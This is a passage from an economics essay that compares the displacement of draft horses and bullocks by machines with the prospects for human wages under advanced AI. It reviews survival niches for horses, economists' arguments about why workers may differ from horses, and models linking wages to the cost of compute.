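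Low wages for mule drivers were also a large part of why the Belton farms kept using mules. One person drove one mule over some 20 acres, and human labour accounted for nearly 38 cents of every dollar spent on growing crops, compared with 21 cents for mule labour.

Both conditions ended within a generation. Owners combined small farms into larger ones, and Csorba thought jobs outside farming had sped this up since the late 1930s. The census figures Olmstead and Rhode collected on the share of farms with any horses or mules show the effect clearly.

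| Region | 1940 | 1959 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Atlantic | 71.6% | 40.6% | 16.0% |
| East South Central | 69.1% | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Mountain | 75.5% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| United States | 71.5% | 30.6% | 20.0% |

By 1969 both southern regions had fallen below the national average. According to Ellenberg, nobody had foreseen how fast or how far the change would go in the Deep South, although the Midwest had already been through it. A leading southern farm journal had assured its readers that draft animals, after serving man for thousands of years, would not vanish at the order of an inventor.

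Small firms may protect human workers less than small farms protected mules. A two-person firm can rent an AI model by the task, without buying a machine or paying for idle time. Robots are more like tractors, because a firm that buys one needs enough work to keep it busy.

### Nine days' work a year

The 1956 survey that Csorba reported shows how little work was left for the animals still on farms. About a third of American farms used a horse or mule for at least one day of farm work, and three-quarters of those farms had no tractor. The average farm in the group used its animals only nine days a year. Among farms that also had a tractor, more than 45 percent used their animals for four days or fewer.

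The remaining jobs were light and intermittent. Measured by area, animals did about 12 percent of the planting with corn and cotton planters, 9 percent of the ploughing with ordinary mouldboard ploughs, and 6 percent of the cultivation with row-crop cultivators. They also cut 5 percent of the hay. Work that needed a large team had gone first. Most of the farms without tractors were under 100 acres, and many of their owners had full-time jobs elsewhere.

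These figures allow a rough estimate of the horse work left in 1956. Farms had 3.9 million horses and mules that year, about 85 percent of them on farms that worked them. If each of those animals worked nine days a year, together they did the work of about 320,000 Illinois farm horses in the 1910s, which averaged about 93 ten-hour days a year. That is less than 2 percent of the 20.7 million workstock of 1923. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because farms with several animals may have used them more.

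Horse-drawn planting also fell more steeply than the number of horses and mules. Multiplying the number of horse-drawn corn and cotton planters by the average area each one covered gives about 124 million acres in 1941 and 11 million in 1956, a fall of roughly nine-tenths, while the number of horses and mules fell by 72 percent. The two acreage figures are not perfectly comparable, since the earlier one includes a type of planter that the later one leaves out.

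Nine days of light work could not have paid for a year of bought feed, shelter and care. Some owners presumably had rough pasture with no better use, so an extra animal cost them almost nothing. Others had riding horses, or an old mule they didn't want to sell for dog food. So even in the region where cheap labour had done most to preserve draft animals, many of the last ones probably no longer earned what they cost to keep.

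### Draft animals in poorer countries

Nobody knows how many animals work today. The charity's report puts the number at 200 million, but an older estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was at least 250 million and possibly more than 300 million. Énergie Cheval's *Animal traction around the world* attributes a figure of 400 million to the FAO. Another charity's report, Brooke's *Working Livestock*, counts about 112 million working horses, donkeys and mules in low- and middle-income countries alone. If that figure and the 200 million were both right, the world would have fewer than 90 million working oxen, buffaloes, camels and other animals, and about a third of them would be Indian bullocks.

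These numbers are too unreliable to show a decline from 400 million to 200 million. Working Animals International found that 81 of the 161 countries in the FAO's data reported no official livestock numbers between 2020 and 2024, so the totals for those 81 are entirely estimates. Countries that do count their livestock often record working oxen simply as cattle.

India has better records. *65 million draught animals*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that 72.6 million male cattle did field work in 1971–72 and 58.5 million in 1996–97. *Bullish turn*, from the same magazine, puts the number of working bullocks at 30.8 million in the latest livestock census as of March 2022. The number fell by 19 percent in the first 25 years and by 47 percent in roughly the next 22.

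As in America, working animals' share of the work in India fell before their numbers did. Draft animals supplied 71 percent of the energy used on Indian farms in 1961 and 23 percent in 1991, according to an estimate from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi quoted in *Bullish turn*. Over almost the same thirty years, *Characteristics and use of draught animal power in India* found that the number of working animals barely changed, from 77.8 million to 77.7 million. The number probably rose and then fell during that period, since Dikhit (2010) found a decline in every livestock census he compared from 1972 on. The power that animals provided per hectare fell by 29 percent between 1971–72 and 2012–13, according to Guru, a scientist at India's National Rice Research Institute. The animals' share therefore fell mainly because farmers added machines.

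The remaining bullocks work mainly for people who can't afford tractors. In Madhya Pradesh, only small farmers in that position still use oxen, according to the state's director of animal husbandry, quoted in the Free Press Journal's report *Bhopal*. Across India, a draft animal works less than an hour a day on average, compared with about three hours for an Illinois farm horse before tractors. Draft animals still work around a fifth of India's sown land.

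On the smallest farms, bullocks often compete with human labour. *Bullish turn* describes Simhachalam, a farmer in Andhra Pradesh who hires himself out with a pair of bullocks and a weeding tool. He charges 750 rupees to weed a hectare, which takes him six hours. Weeding it by hand takes two days and costs about 1,600 rupees in wages. He has worked on at least 150 other farms, which spreads the cost of feeding two animals over far more land than he owns.

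Supporters of draft animals see cases like his as the start of a revival. Some districts have taken up bullock-drawn sprayers, and the state of Karnataka pays half the 90,000-rupee price of one. But the national programme behind much of this had trained only about 22,000 farmers in four years, in a country with some 15 million pairs of bullocks. Governments have also subsidised tractors for decades, so tractors and animals have never competed on price alone.

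Indian farmers also have a way to produce fewer bullocks. A cow has to calve before she gives milk, and about half of all calves are male, so a dairy herd normally supplies young bullocks whether or not anyone wants them for work. *Bhopal* reports that a breeding method popular in Madhya Pradesh now gives a better than 90 percent chance of a female calf. If it spreads, the supply of bullocks will depend on how many farmers want one, as the supply of colts from American horse breeders did without such a method.

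Trends in Africa are harder to measure. Mudamburi and Starkey write in *Draft animal issues, constraints and opportunities in Africa* that most small farmers rely on draft animals or manual labour, and that tractors suit large farms but are uneconomic and hard to supply and service on small ones. In parts of the continent, farmers are still adopting ox ploughs for the first time. Énergie Cheval, again citing the FAO, says that about two-thirds of the world's farmers work mostly by hand. For them, buying an ox is an improvement because it saves labour.

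These farms offer the best evidence for the cheap-labour argument, because tens of millions of animals still work on them despite the spread of tractors. But the people on these farms also earn very little. The International Livestock Research Institute's *Invisible livestock* observes that being poor means relying on working animals. Economies where labour has stayed competitive with machines in this way have mostly had very low wages.

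### Where machines cannot go, or cannot run

Some animals are still used because they suit the terrain better than machines do. Mules carry the mail down an eight-mile trail to Supai, a village in the Grand Canyon that no road reaches. Loggers use horses and oxen on steep slopes, and in woods where heavy machinery would damage the soil or the trees they want to leave standing. Bullocks have the same advantage on the small terraces and narrow paths of India's hills. Nobody publishes a reliable count of pack and logging animals, but there must be very few left in rich countries.

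Ranches are the largest American example. Horses can cross rivers, swamps and broken country that stop a pickup truck, and many ranchers prefer how cattle respond to horses. The American Horse Council, the industry's lobby group, put the number of working horses at 537,261, about 7 percent of all American horses, in a 2017 breakdown reported by Veterinary33.

This advantage is shrinking. In 2025 Farmer Mac, which finances American farm lending, reported that many ranchers had replaced horses with small off-road vehicles, some of which now rival a horse on difficult terrain. North American sales of these vehicles totalled 805,000 in 2023, although ranchers bought only a small proportion. A vehicle costs more at first, but a horse needs feed and veterinary care even when nobody is using it. Ranchers still use horses on ground that the vehicles can't handle.

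Fuel supplies can also fail. Cuba's farms relied heavily on tractors until the Soviet collapse cut off their cheap oil. In the early 1990s, the country trained tens of thousands of oxen to plough because many of its tractors had stopped running, although oxen were no better or cheaper than before. It could do this fairly quickly because it already kept cattle for milk and beef.

Working animals have survived mainly because the available machines do their jobs badly or not at all, rather than because the animals are cheap to keep. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) surveyed owners about their spending, including purchases of equipment and other investments. It found that a working horse cost almost $13,000 in 2022 if its owner belonged to a horse association, and about $5,000 otherwise. An animal kept because machines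 do its job badly can be replaced once a better machine arrives.

### Where rules keep machines out

Old Order Amish churches forbid members to own cars, and most forbid tractors in the fields. The Amish therefore drive horse-drawn buggies and farm with teams of horses and mules, some of them a few miles from neighbours with the latest machinery. The 2017 breakdown gives 156,430 Amish-owned horses. This figure is probably rough, because the Amish don't answer online surveys, and the Maryland study had to estimate the number of Amish horses from population figures and other research.

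The cost of a tractor normally limits what a farmer will pay for a horse's work. A rule against tractors removes that limit, so an Amish farmer will pay up to the value of what the horse adds to the harvest, even if a tractor would be cheaper. The Amish themselves take on the slower field work and the hours of feeding and grooming because they value what the rule protects.

Such a rule can last a long time. The Amish population doubles about every twenty years, so their draft horses may well be the only large group in America that is growing, though many Amish now work in trades rather than on farms. The federal Wilderness Act of 1964 has a similar effect on a smaller scale. It bars motor vehicles from protected wilderness, with some exceptions, so pack mules still have work on trails that vehicles might otherwise use.

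These horses' work depends on the people who make the rule. If an Amish community allowed tractors, its horses would face the same competition that other farmers' horses faced in 1940.

### Horses that people keep for pleasure

The Horse Association of America began in 1919 as a campaign to defend draft animals against the tractor. It added mules to its name in the 1930s. In 1948, according to Miller, it went back to the old name because it had shifted its focus from work animals to pleasure horses.

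USDA counted 5.3 million horses, mules and related animals in the United States as of January 1999. Olmstead and Rhode note that over 3.2 million lived on farms, more than in 1960, and that owners kept almost all of them for recreation. The newest national count, in the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study*, is 6.65 million. The difference between the two figures isn't evidence of growth, because the council uses household surveys and includes many horses that USDA's counts miss.

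The council's own estimate of the horse population was 9.2 million in 2003, according to US Equestrian's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever*, and had fallen to 7.2 million by 2017. American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* called the further drop to 6.6 million a "slight downshift", but the estimate fell 28 percent over the full twenty years.

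Breeders have cut back even more. New registrations across eleven breed groups fell from 277,000 in 2001 to 105,000 in 2019, then recovered to 124,000 by 2022. The American Horse Council Foundation attributes much of the decline to the recession that began in 2007. Farmer Mac found 26 percent fewer farms with 24 or fewer horses in 2022 than in 2012, and points to rising costs and to fewer people growing up around livestock. Some owners have moved their horses to large commercial stables, whose number has grown.

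Even so, horses kept for pleasure have lasted far better than horses kept for work. In the council's 2023 figures, racing, competition and recreation each add between $14 billion and $16 billion a year directly to the economy, while traditional working horses add $2.6 billion. The council has a reason to make the industry look important, but that doesn't explain why the leisure uses come out so far ahead of work.

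People keep recreational and racing horses because they want the horse itself or the race it runs, not because horses are cheap. In the Maryland survey, owners who belonged to an association spent about $19,000 a year on each recreational horse and $40,000 on each racing Thoroughbred, again including investments. Other owners spent around $3,000 on a recreational horse. A farmer who spent more on a horse than its work was worth lost money and eventually stopped, but a rider who does the same is buying something he wants, as another person might buy a boat.

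The customers need money, though. A third of the horse owners in the council's survey had household incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 19 percent of all households. Only 4 percent had incomes below $25,000, compared with 17 percent of all households. Demand for horses might grow if machines made most goods cheap and people richer, but it would shrink if the people who like horses lost their incomes.

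This demand was mainly for different kinds of horse, so it kept horses numerous without rescuing the animals that tractors displaced. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, so racing expanded as farm work for horses collapsed. But racing stables had no use for plough mules, and Quarter Horses, rather than the heavy draft breeds, came to dominate riding and competition.

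### How much of the old herd each use kept

The table compares the main American survivors with the 26.7 million horses and mules on farms in 1918. The figure for pleasure horses is the total number of horses in 2023 minus an estimate of the number that work.

| Reason for survival | Animals | Share of the 1918 farm herd | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small farms and cheap labour, south-eastern states, 1958 | 1.3 million | 5% | Mostly gone by 1969 |
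| Ranching and other traditional work, 2017 | 537,000 | 2% | Probably falling |
| Amish rules, 2017 | 156,000 | 0.6% | Probably growing |
| Racing, riding, showing and company, 2023 | about 6 million | 22% | Falling since 2003 |

The first row overstates how much work cheap labour preserved, since it includes riding horses and mules that worked nine days a year. Even with those animals included, it is a twentieth of the old herd, and it lasted only until farms grew and wages rose in the South. India kept a much larger share of its bullocks, with 42 percent of the 1971–72 number still working at the latest count, but they are declining for similar reasons.

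Anyone who expects people to stay in work because they are cheap can cite the small farms, but must also accept the poverty that went with them. Pleasure horses support the hope that people will keep paying for human work because they want a human to do it. For horses, this kind of demand has been more durable and has never depended on their being cheap, though it kept fewer than a quarter as many animals as farms once had.

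## What human workers have that horses lacked

People can do more kinds of work than horses could. They can also use new tools, own property and vote, and other people want their company. Economists who reject the comparison with horses usually rely on one or more of these differences. All of them are real, but a difference protects wages only if it makes someone willing to pay more for a person's work than that person's upkeep costs.

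### Doing more than one job

Horton argued in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse* that horses lost their work because they were too specialised. A horse could push or pull, so a machine that did both better could take nearly all its work. Most low-paid human jobs mix physical, intellectual and emotional skills. A truck driver may also take stock, do simple repairs, operate a forklift and deal with customers, and could move to many other jobs at similar pay with little training. An accountant can move to fewer jobs without long retraining or a large pay cut. Horton therefore thought specialised professionals were the workers most like horses.

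He also argued that displaced drivers would not push wages down much, because they would spread out over many occupations. His employment figures support this if trucking is the only occupation affected. He listed 24 large, lower-paid American occupations, with 2.5 million truck drivers and 29.7 million people in the other 22 occupations. If every driver lost their job and moved into one of those 22, employment in them would grow by about 8 percent.

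If AI also took over the six clerical and customer-service occupations on the list, 13.4 million people would be looking for work in occupations that employ 18.8 million, or about seven newcomers for every ten people already there. The workers would be as versatile as before, but they would have far fewer occupations to move into, and wages in those occupations would probably fall.

Horses were also more versatile than Horton allows. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how horses displaced by railways and other inventions moved to new tasks, until the internal combustion engine could replace them in almost everything. Versatility protected horses only while there were enough tasks in which their work was worth its cost, and the same condition applies to people. But people can do many more things than horses, so removing that protection should take a far more general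 machine, and probably much longer.

A job's mix of skills may also protect it less than Horton thought. In his later work with Demirer and colleagues, a firm sometimes gives AI a step that people do better, to avoid interrupting a run of automated steps.

### Using new tools

Tabarrok adds that people are imperfect substitutes for AI, while engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses. He draws a comparison with workers who have a college degree and those who don't. The elasticity of substitution between these two groups, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other, is just under 2. If graduates became 10 percent more expensive relative to other workers, employers would reduce the ratio of graduates to other workers by a little under 20 percent. For perfect substitutes the elasticity is infinite, so even a tiny difference in cost would make employers switch completely.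 If two groups of people differ this much, Tabarrok thinks, people and AI must differ more.

His account of horses is less convincing. He writes that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at all their tasks, but early tractors could plough but not weed corn, so corn farmers kept their horses until manufacturers built a tractor that did both. Imperfect substitution therefore doesn't distinguish people from horses.

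A reader replying to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong explained why comparative advantage may not be enough for people either. Suppose a person needs 100 watts of power to live, while an AI system needs 10. The AI is a thousand times as good as the best programmer but only twice as good as the best economist, so the person has a comparative advantage in economics. But the power that keeps one economist alive could run ten AI systems, which would do the work of twenty economists. The reader called the 100 watts a "biologically-imposed minimum wage". This hypothetical example shows that people can be very different from AI and still cost more to support than their work is worth.

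Tabarrok also points out that wages have risen over the long run even though the number of competing workers has grown enormously. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains why this history may be a poor guide. Economists have good evidence that labour keeps its value as the population grows, because people find new things to do, and that manufactured products get cheaper as factories make more of them. An AI worker is both labour and a manufactured product, so the two principles conflict. Another reader of Tabarrok's essay estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes.

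Tabarrok's better argument is that people can use what AI invents. Farmers still earn a good living although food has become very cheap, because machines let each farmer produce much more. He writes that horses "can't drive a tractor." He expects people to keep moving up in this way, until perhaps everyone runs a company staffed by AI.

Better equipment helped horses as well as farmers. Canals and other inventions multiplied the work a horse could do, and a horse was worth more to a farmer when it had a reaper to pull. But the tractor replaced the horse and still needed a farmer to drive it.

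Suppose a tractor and driver together produce $500 worth of work a day, and the tractor costs $100. A farmer could pay the driver up to $400 as long as only a person can drive the tractor. If an automatic driver becomes available for $50 a day, no farmer has a reason to pay a human more than $50, even though the tractor is as productive as before. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a general version of this limit, in which wages converge on the cost of the compute that could do the same work.

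New tools raise wages as long as someone has to operate them and nothing can do so more cheaply than a person. Nearly every tool so far has met those conditions, which is why the historical record looks so encouraging. But AI developers are trying to build systems that can operate tools and run companies on their own.

Tabarrok accepts that his argument isn't a proof and gives two ways it could fail. Robots could catch up with people while AI's intelligence stalls, which would bring machines closer to perfect substitutes for people without making the economy much richer. Or AI could create something that people can't make but choose to spend most of their income on, such as status goods in a virtual world.

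### Where the saved money goes

When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on something else. Albrecht bases his case for human work on where that money goes. The price of a cup of coffee pays the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. Economists call their work the labour embodied in the coffee. Albrecht argues that demand for labour would collapse only if everything people buy lost all its embodied labour.

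AI reduces the labour an industry needs for each unit it produces, but it also lowers prices, so the industry can sell more units. If AI halves the labour in a product, sales have to double to keep the same number of people in work. Albrecht cites research by the economist Bessen on the textile industry, where power looms reduced the labour in each yard of cloth but employment grew for decades because cheap cloth sold so well. Eventually demand levelled off, and further automation reduced the number of jobs.

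Money that people don't spend in one industry can create work in another. In 1929 Americans spent most of their consumer budget on physical goods, but about two-thirds now goes on services, which generally pay a larger share of their income to workers. Albrecht also finds that the industries that buy the most software, relative to their size, pay workers 67 percent of the value they add, compared with 55 percent in the industries that buy the least. This is weak evidence about advanced AI, because companies with many office workers need a lot of software, and until recently that software couldn't do most of those workers' jobs.

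To show how hard it would be for demand for human labour to reach zero, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy. The other 15 percent of spending goes to things like surgery, elder care, live performance and skilled trades, and at least 30 percent of that spending pays for human labour. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent.

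The multiplication is correct, but Albrecht assumed both numbers. If only 5 percent of spending went to such things, and a tenth of that paid for human work, the same calculation would give 0.5 percent. He describes 4.5 percent as the lowest possible figure, but it is the lowest only if his assumptions hold.

Even if the 4.5 percent figure is right, what a worker would earn also depends on total national income. The table assumes that workers receive 60 percent of national income today, that their number stays the same, and that their share falls to 4.5 percent. Income is adjusted for inflation.

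| Total income compared with today | Average pay compared with today |
|---|---|
| The same | 7.5% |
| 5 times as large | 37.5% |
| 13.3 times as large | 100% |
| 50 times as large | 375% |

Albrecht is therefore right that workers can earn more while their share of income falls, provided the economy grows enough. Total income would take about 88 years to grow 13.3-fold at 3 percent growth a year, and about ten years at 30 percent, a rate some people think advanced AI could make possible. Even if average pay rose, most of the 4.5 percent could go to a few surgeons and famous performers, leaving everyone else with very little in a very rich economy.

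Albrecht expects human labour to avoid a collapse, but his definition of collapse is too strict because it requires spending on that labour to fall to zero. By that definition, the work of horses never collapsed either, since ranchers still use them and some of the money Americans spend still pays for horse work.

### Goods that people value because a person made them

Albrecht's argument depends on people continuing to buy human work when machines offer something cheaper. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives a reason to think they will. He expects people to spend more on things whose value depends on the person providing them as AI makes ordinary goods cheap and people richer. He calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its shops with more automation and fewer staff,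 decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

Imas relies partly on how spending has changed as countries have got richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whose work he cites, estimated that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of the shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest. Rich households today show a similar pattern. The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

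Imas also ran experiments on why people want such things. In one, participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product after they learned that a random group of other people would be unable to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. In another, people bid for art prints they believed to be either one of many copies or the only one. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the difference to a sense that anything made with AI is easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

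These experiments measure what people will pay for exclusivity rather than for human work. The first did not compare human-made and AI-made versions. The second shows that exclusivity adds more value to human art than to AI art, but the 44 and 21 percent figures don't measure how much more people would pay for a human print than for an AI print when there are many copies of both. Exclusivity also made the AI prints more valuable, so a company could profit by limiting their supply too.

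Other experiments suggest that people may overstate how much they care who made something. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested 654 people's reactions to a short story, using real incentives. Almost 40 percent said afterwards that they would have paid less if AI had written it. But their choices did not match what they said, and those who believed AI had written the story spent just as long reading it (Stuff, 2025). In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made art more highly when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. An artist could use that contrast to charge more, but only while customers are thinking about it.

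Chess is a better example of a lasting preference for people. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, yet the game was more popular in 2022 than it had been for decades. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind concludes that spectators care about human achievement as well as the quality of the moves. In other cases people turned out to care mainly about the result. Plenty of people now file their taxes with software and pay at automated checkouts, although many professionals believed that their clients needed a personal touch. Susskind also thinks that tastes could change as machines improve, and that people might come to admire music because an AI composed it.

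The economist Philip Trammell takes the preference for human work seriously in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. He begins with a simple model in which even a weak preference can make labour the largest part of the economy. A person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, and in both cases each extra unit adds less than the one before. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. The table keeps human-made goods fixed at one unit per person while machines produce more and more.

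| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. They spend nearly all their money on human-made goods, although these provide only a small part of their total satisfaction.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, because machines will also invent new things for people to want. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and less than 20 percent today, although its makers could control the supply and many people were loyal to it. Its share fell because companies kept inventing other drinks. If 7Up had been the only alternative, people would have tired of it and the original Coke would have kept its value.

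Trammell accounts for new inventions by changing the first part of the formula to N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N grows as people or machines develop new goods. A larger N raises the maximum satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide and means people tire of them more slowly. With one unit of human-made goods per person, as before, labour receives about 9 percent of spending if N and K are both 10, and about 1 percent if both are 100. If K rose to 100 while N stayed at 10, labour would receive about 99 percent.

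Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi may not want a ride with a human driver even for free, just as few people would give up their car for a free ride in a slow carriage. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a human concert means giving up something better. Rich people will also be able to spend money on scarce things other than human labour, such as beaches, other natural resources and historical objects.

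Trammell and Imas disagree mostly about how much work belongs in this category. Trammell points out that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the American economy, and wages in the sector less than 0.6 percent. Imas includes care, teaching and hospitality, and estimates that nearly 50 million Americans work in relational sectors. His broader definition is reasonable, but the number of people in those jobs is weak evidence of a preference for people, because machines can't yet do most of the work. Hospitals, for example, might or might not still want nurses if machines could do the job.

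Imas and Trammell also draw different lessons from what rich people buy. Imas thinks that the handmade clothes and hand-prepared food the rich buy show what everyone will want when they have more money. Trammell replied that the rich were probably already spending more than the poor on such things in the Dark Ages. People are hundreds of times richer now but spend almost nothing on human performers, mainly because there are so many new things to buy. This is a strong objection to predicting what people will buy in a century from what billionaires buy today, though it is weaker for the next decade or two, when most things on sale will still be familiar.

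Neither Imas nor Trammell expects labour's share of income to rise. Imas says it may well shrink but will remain substantial, while Trammell thinks it will eventually approach zero. Trammell thinks wages could rise even as the share falls, but he also considers it possible that they fall to zero. Albrecht's main reply to such long-run arguments is that he expects the replacement of workers to take a long time, according to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*.

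A preference for human work will probably support some good jobs for a long time, but it is much less certain that it can support a whole workforce. Riding and racing kept some horses in use, but fewer than a quarter as many as farms once had. Customers also need enough money to pay for human work. If a tenth of the population owned nearly everything, each owner would have to employ nine people full-time to keep everyone else in work.

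### Owning machines and making laws

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that might replace them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that individuals own all the non-government wealth in capitalist countries, either directly or indirectly, such as through pension funds. Someone with enough shares in AI companies could live comfortably even if nobody would pay for their work.

Owning investments protects a person's income without making their labour any more necessary. It also lets them accept a wage too low to live on. Suppose living costs $5 a day and a person's work is worth $1 a day. Someone with no other income can't survive on that wage, but someone who gets $10 a day from investments can take the job if they like it, because any positive wage adds to what they already have.

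Ownership is very unequal, however. The poorer half of American households held 1.1 percent of the shares and mutual funds owned by households in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). CBS News reported that the richest 1 percent held 31.7 percent of all household wealth in late 2025, about $55 trillion, roughly as much as the bottom 90 percent. A rise in share prices can therefore increase average household wealth while adding almost nothing to the wealth of the poorer half. In 2015 the World Economic Forum published an article that raised the question of what would happen to people without property if, like horses, they were no longer worth their upkeep.

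Voters can spread ownership more widely. In 1976 Alaska set up a fund to invest part of its oil revenue, after voters approved the plan by two to one. The fund pays eligible residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that a "robot dividend" could work similarly.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill along these lines in June 2026. It would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a public fund that would pay dividends and help finance housing and other public needs. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that an initial dividend of 5 percent would pay each American about $1,000 a year. The bill is only a proposal, and a congressional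 report warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026).

Nobody could live on $1,000 a year in the United States. Paying everyone $20,000 at the same rate would take a fund of about $140 trillion, roughly four-fifths of all American household wealth in late 2025. If AI did replace most workers, the companies that owned it would presumably be worth far more than they are now, and the same half share would pay people much more. A public stake would therefore be most useful if most people lost their jobs to AI, but it would not replace many wages today.

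Laws can also protect work directly, by requiring a person to do it. Susskind gives the examples of criminal sentencing and life-or-death medical decisions, which many people believe a human should make even if a machine would do it better. Albrecht expects legal requirements to keep people in surgery, aviation and structural engineering. Like the Amish ban on tractors, these rules keep out a cheaper competitor, and the public accepts higher costs or slower service as a result.

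Such rules last only as long as people support them. People who want human judges because they make fewer mistakes will have no reason to keep the rule once machines make fewer still, but those who think only a person has the right to judge another person may never change their minds. Susskind suspects that even they will waver if the machines become good enough.

Political rights may also give people less power when their labour is worth less. Strikes work because employers lose money when people stop working, but owners who didn't need workers would lose nothing. People could still vote, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that they could revolt, which horses never did. The economist Patrick Francois considered a world where production largely doesn't need people. He expected the successful societies to be those that share the owners' income with people who own only their labour, but he did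 not assume that every society would manage this.

### Which differences protect wages

The table sorts the differences by what they can protect and the condition each one depends on.

| What people have | What it can protect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do many kinds of work | Wages | Enough tasks remain in which a person's work is worth its cost |
| Ability to use new tools | Wages | The tools need operators, and people are the cheapest ones |
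| Customers who want a person | Wages | Enough of these customers exist and have money |
| Laws that require a person | Wages | Voters and governments keep the laws |
| Shares, land and other property | Income | A person owns enough to live on |
| Votes and the ability to revolt | Income, and wages where laws require a person | Governments respond |
| Being an imperfect substitute for AI | Neither | Labour has a price, but it can be below upkeep |
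| Some human labour in what people buy | Neither | Pay also depends on total income and how many workers share it |

Horses had most of the advantages in the table to some degree. They moved between jobs and worked with better equipment, some customers wanted a horse for its own sake, and a rule in Amish communities still protects their work. People have much more of each, which is a good reason to expect human work to last longer. Horses entirely lacked only property and political power, but these mainly protect people's incomes rather than the need for their labour.

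## What economic models say wages would fall to

The cost of using a tractor limited what a farmer would pay for a horse's work. If AI could do every job, the cost of the computing power it runs on would limit wages in the same way, except where customers insisted on a human.

Economists who have modelled this situation mostly accept the limit, but they disagree about how low it would be relative to the price of food, housing and other necessities. Depending on the assumptions, average wages could end up higher than today's, fall to a fraction of them, or fall below subsistence.

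### How a shortage of compute could keep people in work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a well-known case for optimism, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could have well-paid jobs even though AI may become better than people at everything. He argues that there will never be enough compute to use AI for every task, so people will use AI where it is most valuable and do the rest themselves.

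In his example, an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 by seeing the patient. The total is $2,200 if the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient, so the doctor keeps the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

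This result depends on the AI having other work worth $2,000. If compute became so plentiful that AI had already done all the most valuable engineering, its best remaining use might be worth only $500. The doctor and the AI would then produce $700 between them if the doctor saw the patient, but the AI would produce $1,000 by seeing the patient itself, so the clinic would no longer need the doctor for that appointment.

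Smith replies that no amount of compute would be enough to cause this, because as AI makes society richer, people have more to spend, which raises the value of AI's best uses and therefore its opportunity cost. The opportunity cost may rise in this way, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that it will.

Smith says his argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute could be such a limit because human brains don't run on it, but energy couldn't because people need it too. If energy were all it took to make more compute, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks horses lost a similar competition for resources. Feed was getting cheaper, but city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses had more profitable uses.

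He expects compute to stay scarce, partly because chip factories are expensive and their cost doubles about every four years. But when he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible rather than certain, and he argued for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. Governments may therefore have to create the shortage that protects workers.

Compute would be scarce at first. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At the same pace, it would be enough to run one virtual worker for every person alive in about eight years. The estimate assumes that a brain performs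 10^15 operations a second. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, reaching that point would take about eight years longer.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what happens once compute is plentiful. In his model, AGI means that some finite amount of compute can do each kind of work, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

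He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, and if the supply of that work stayed fixed, its price would rise out of control. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He suggests that the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

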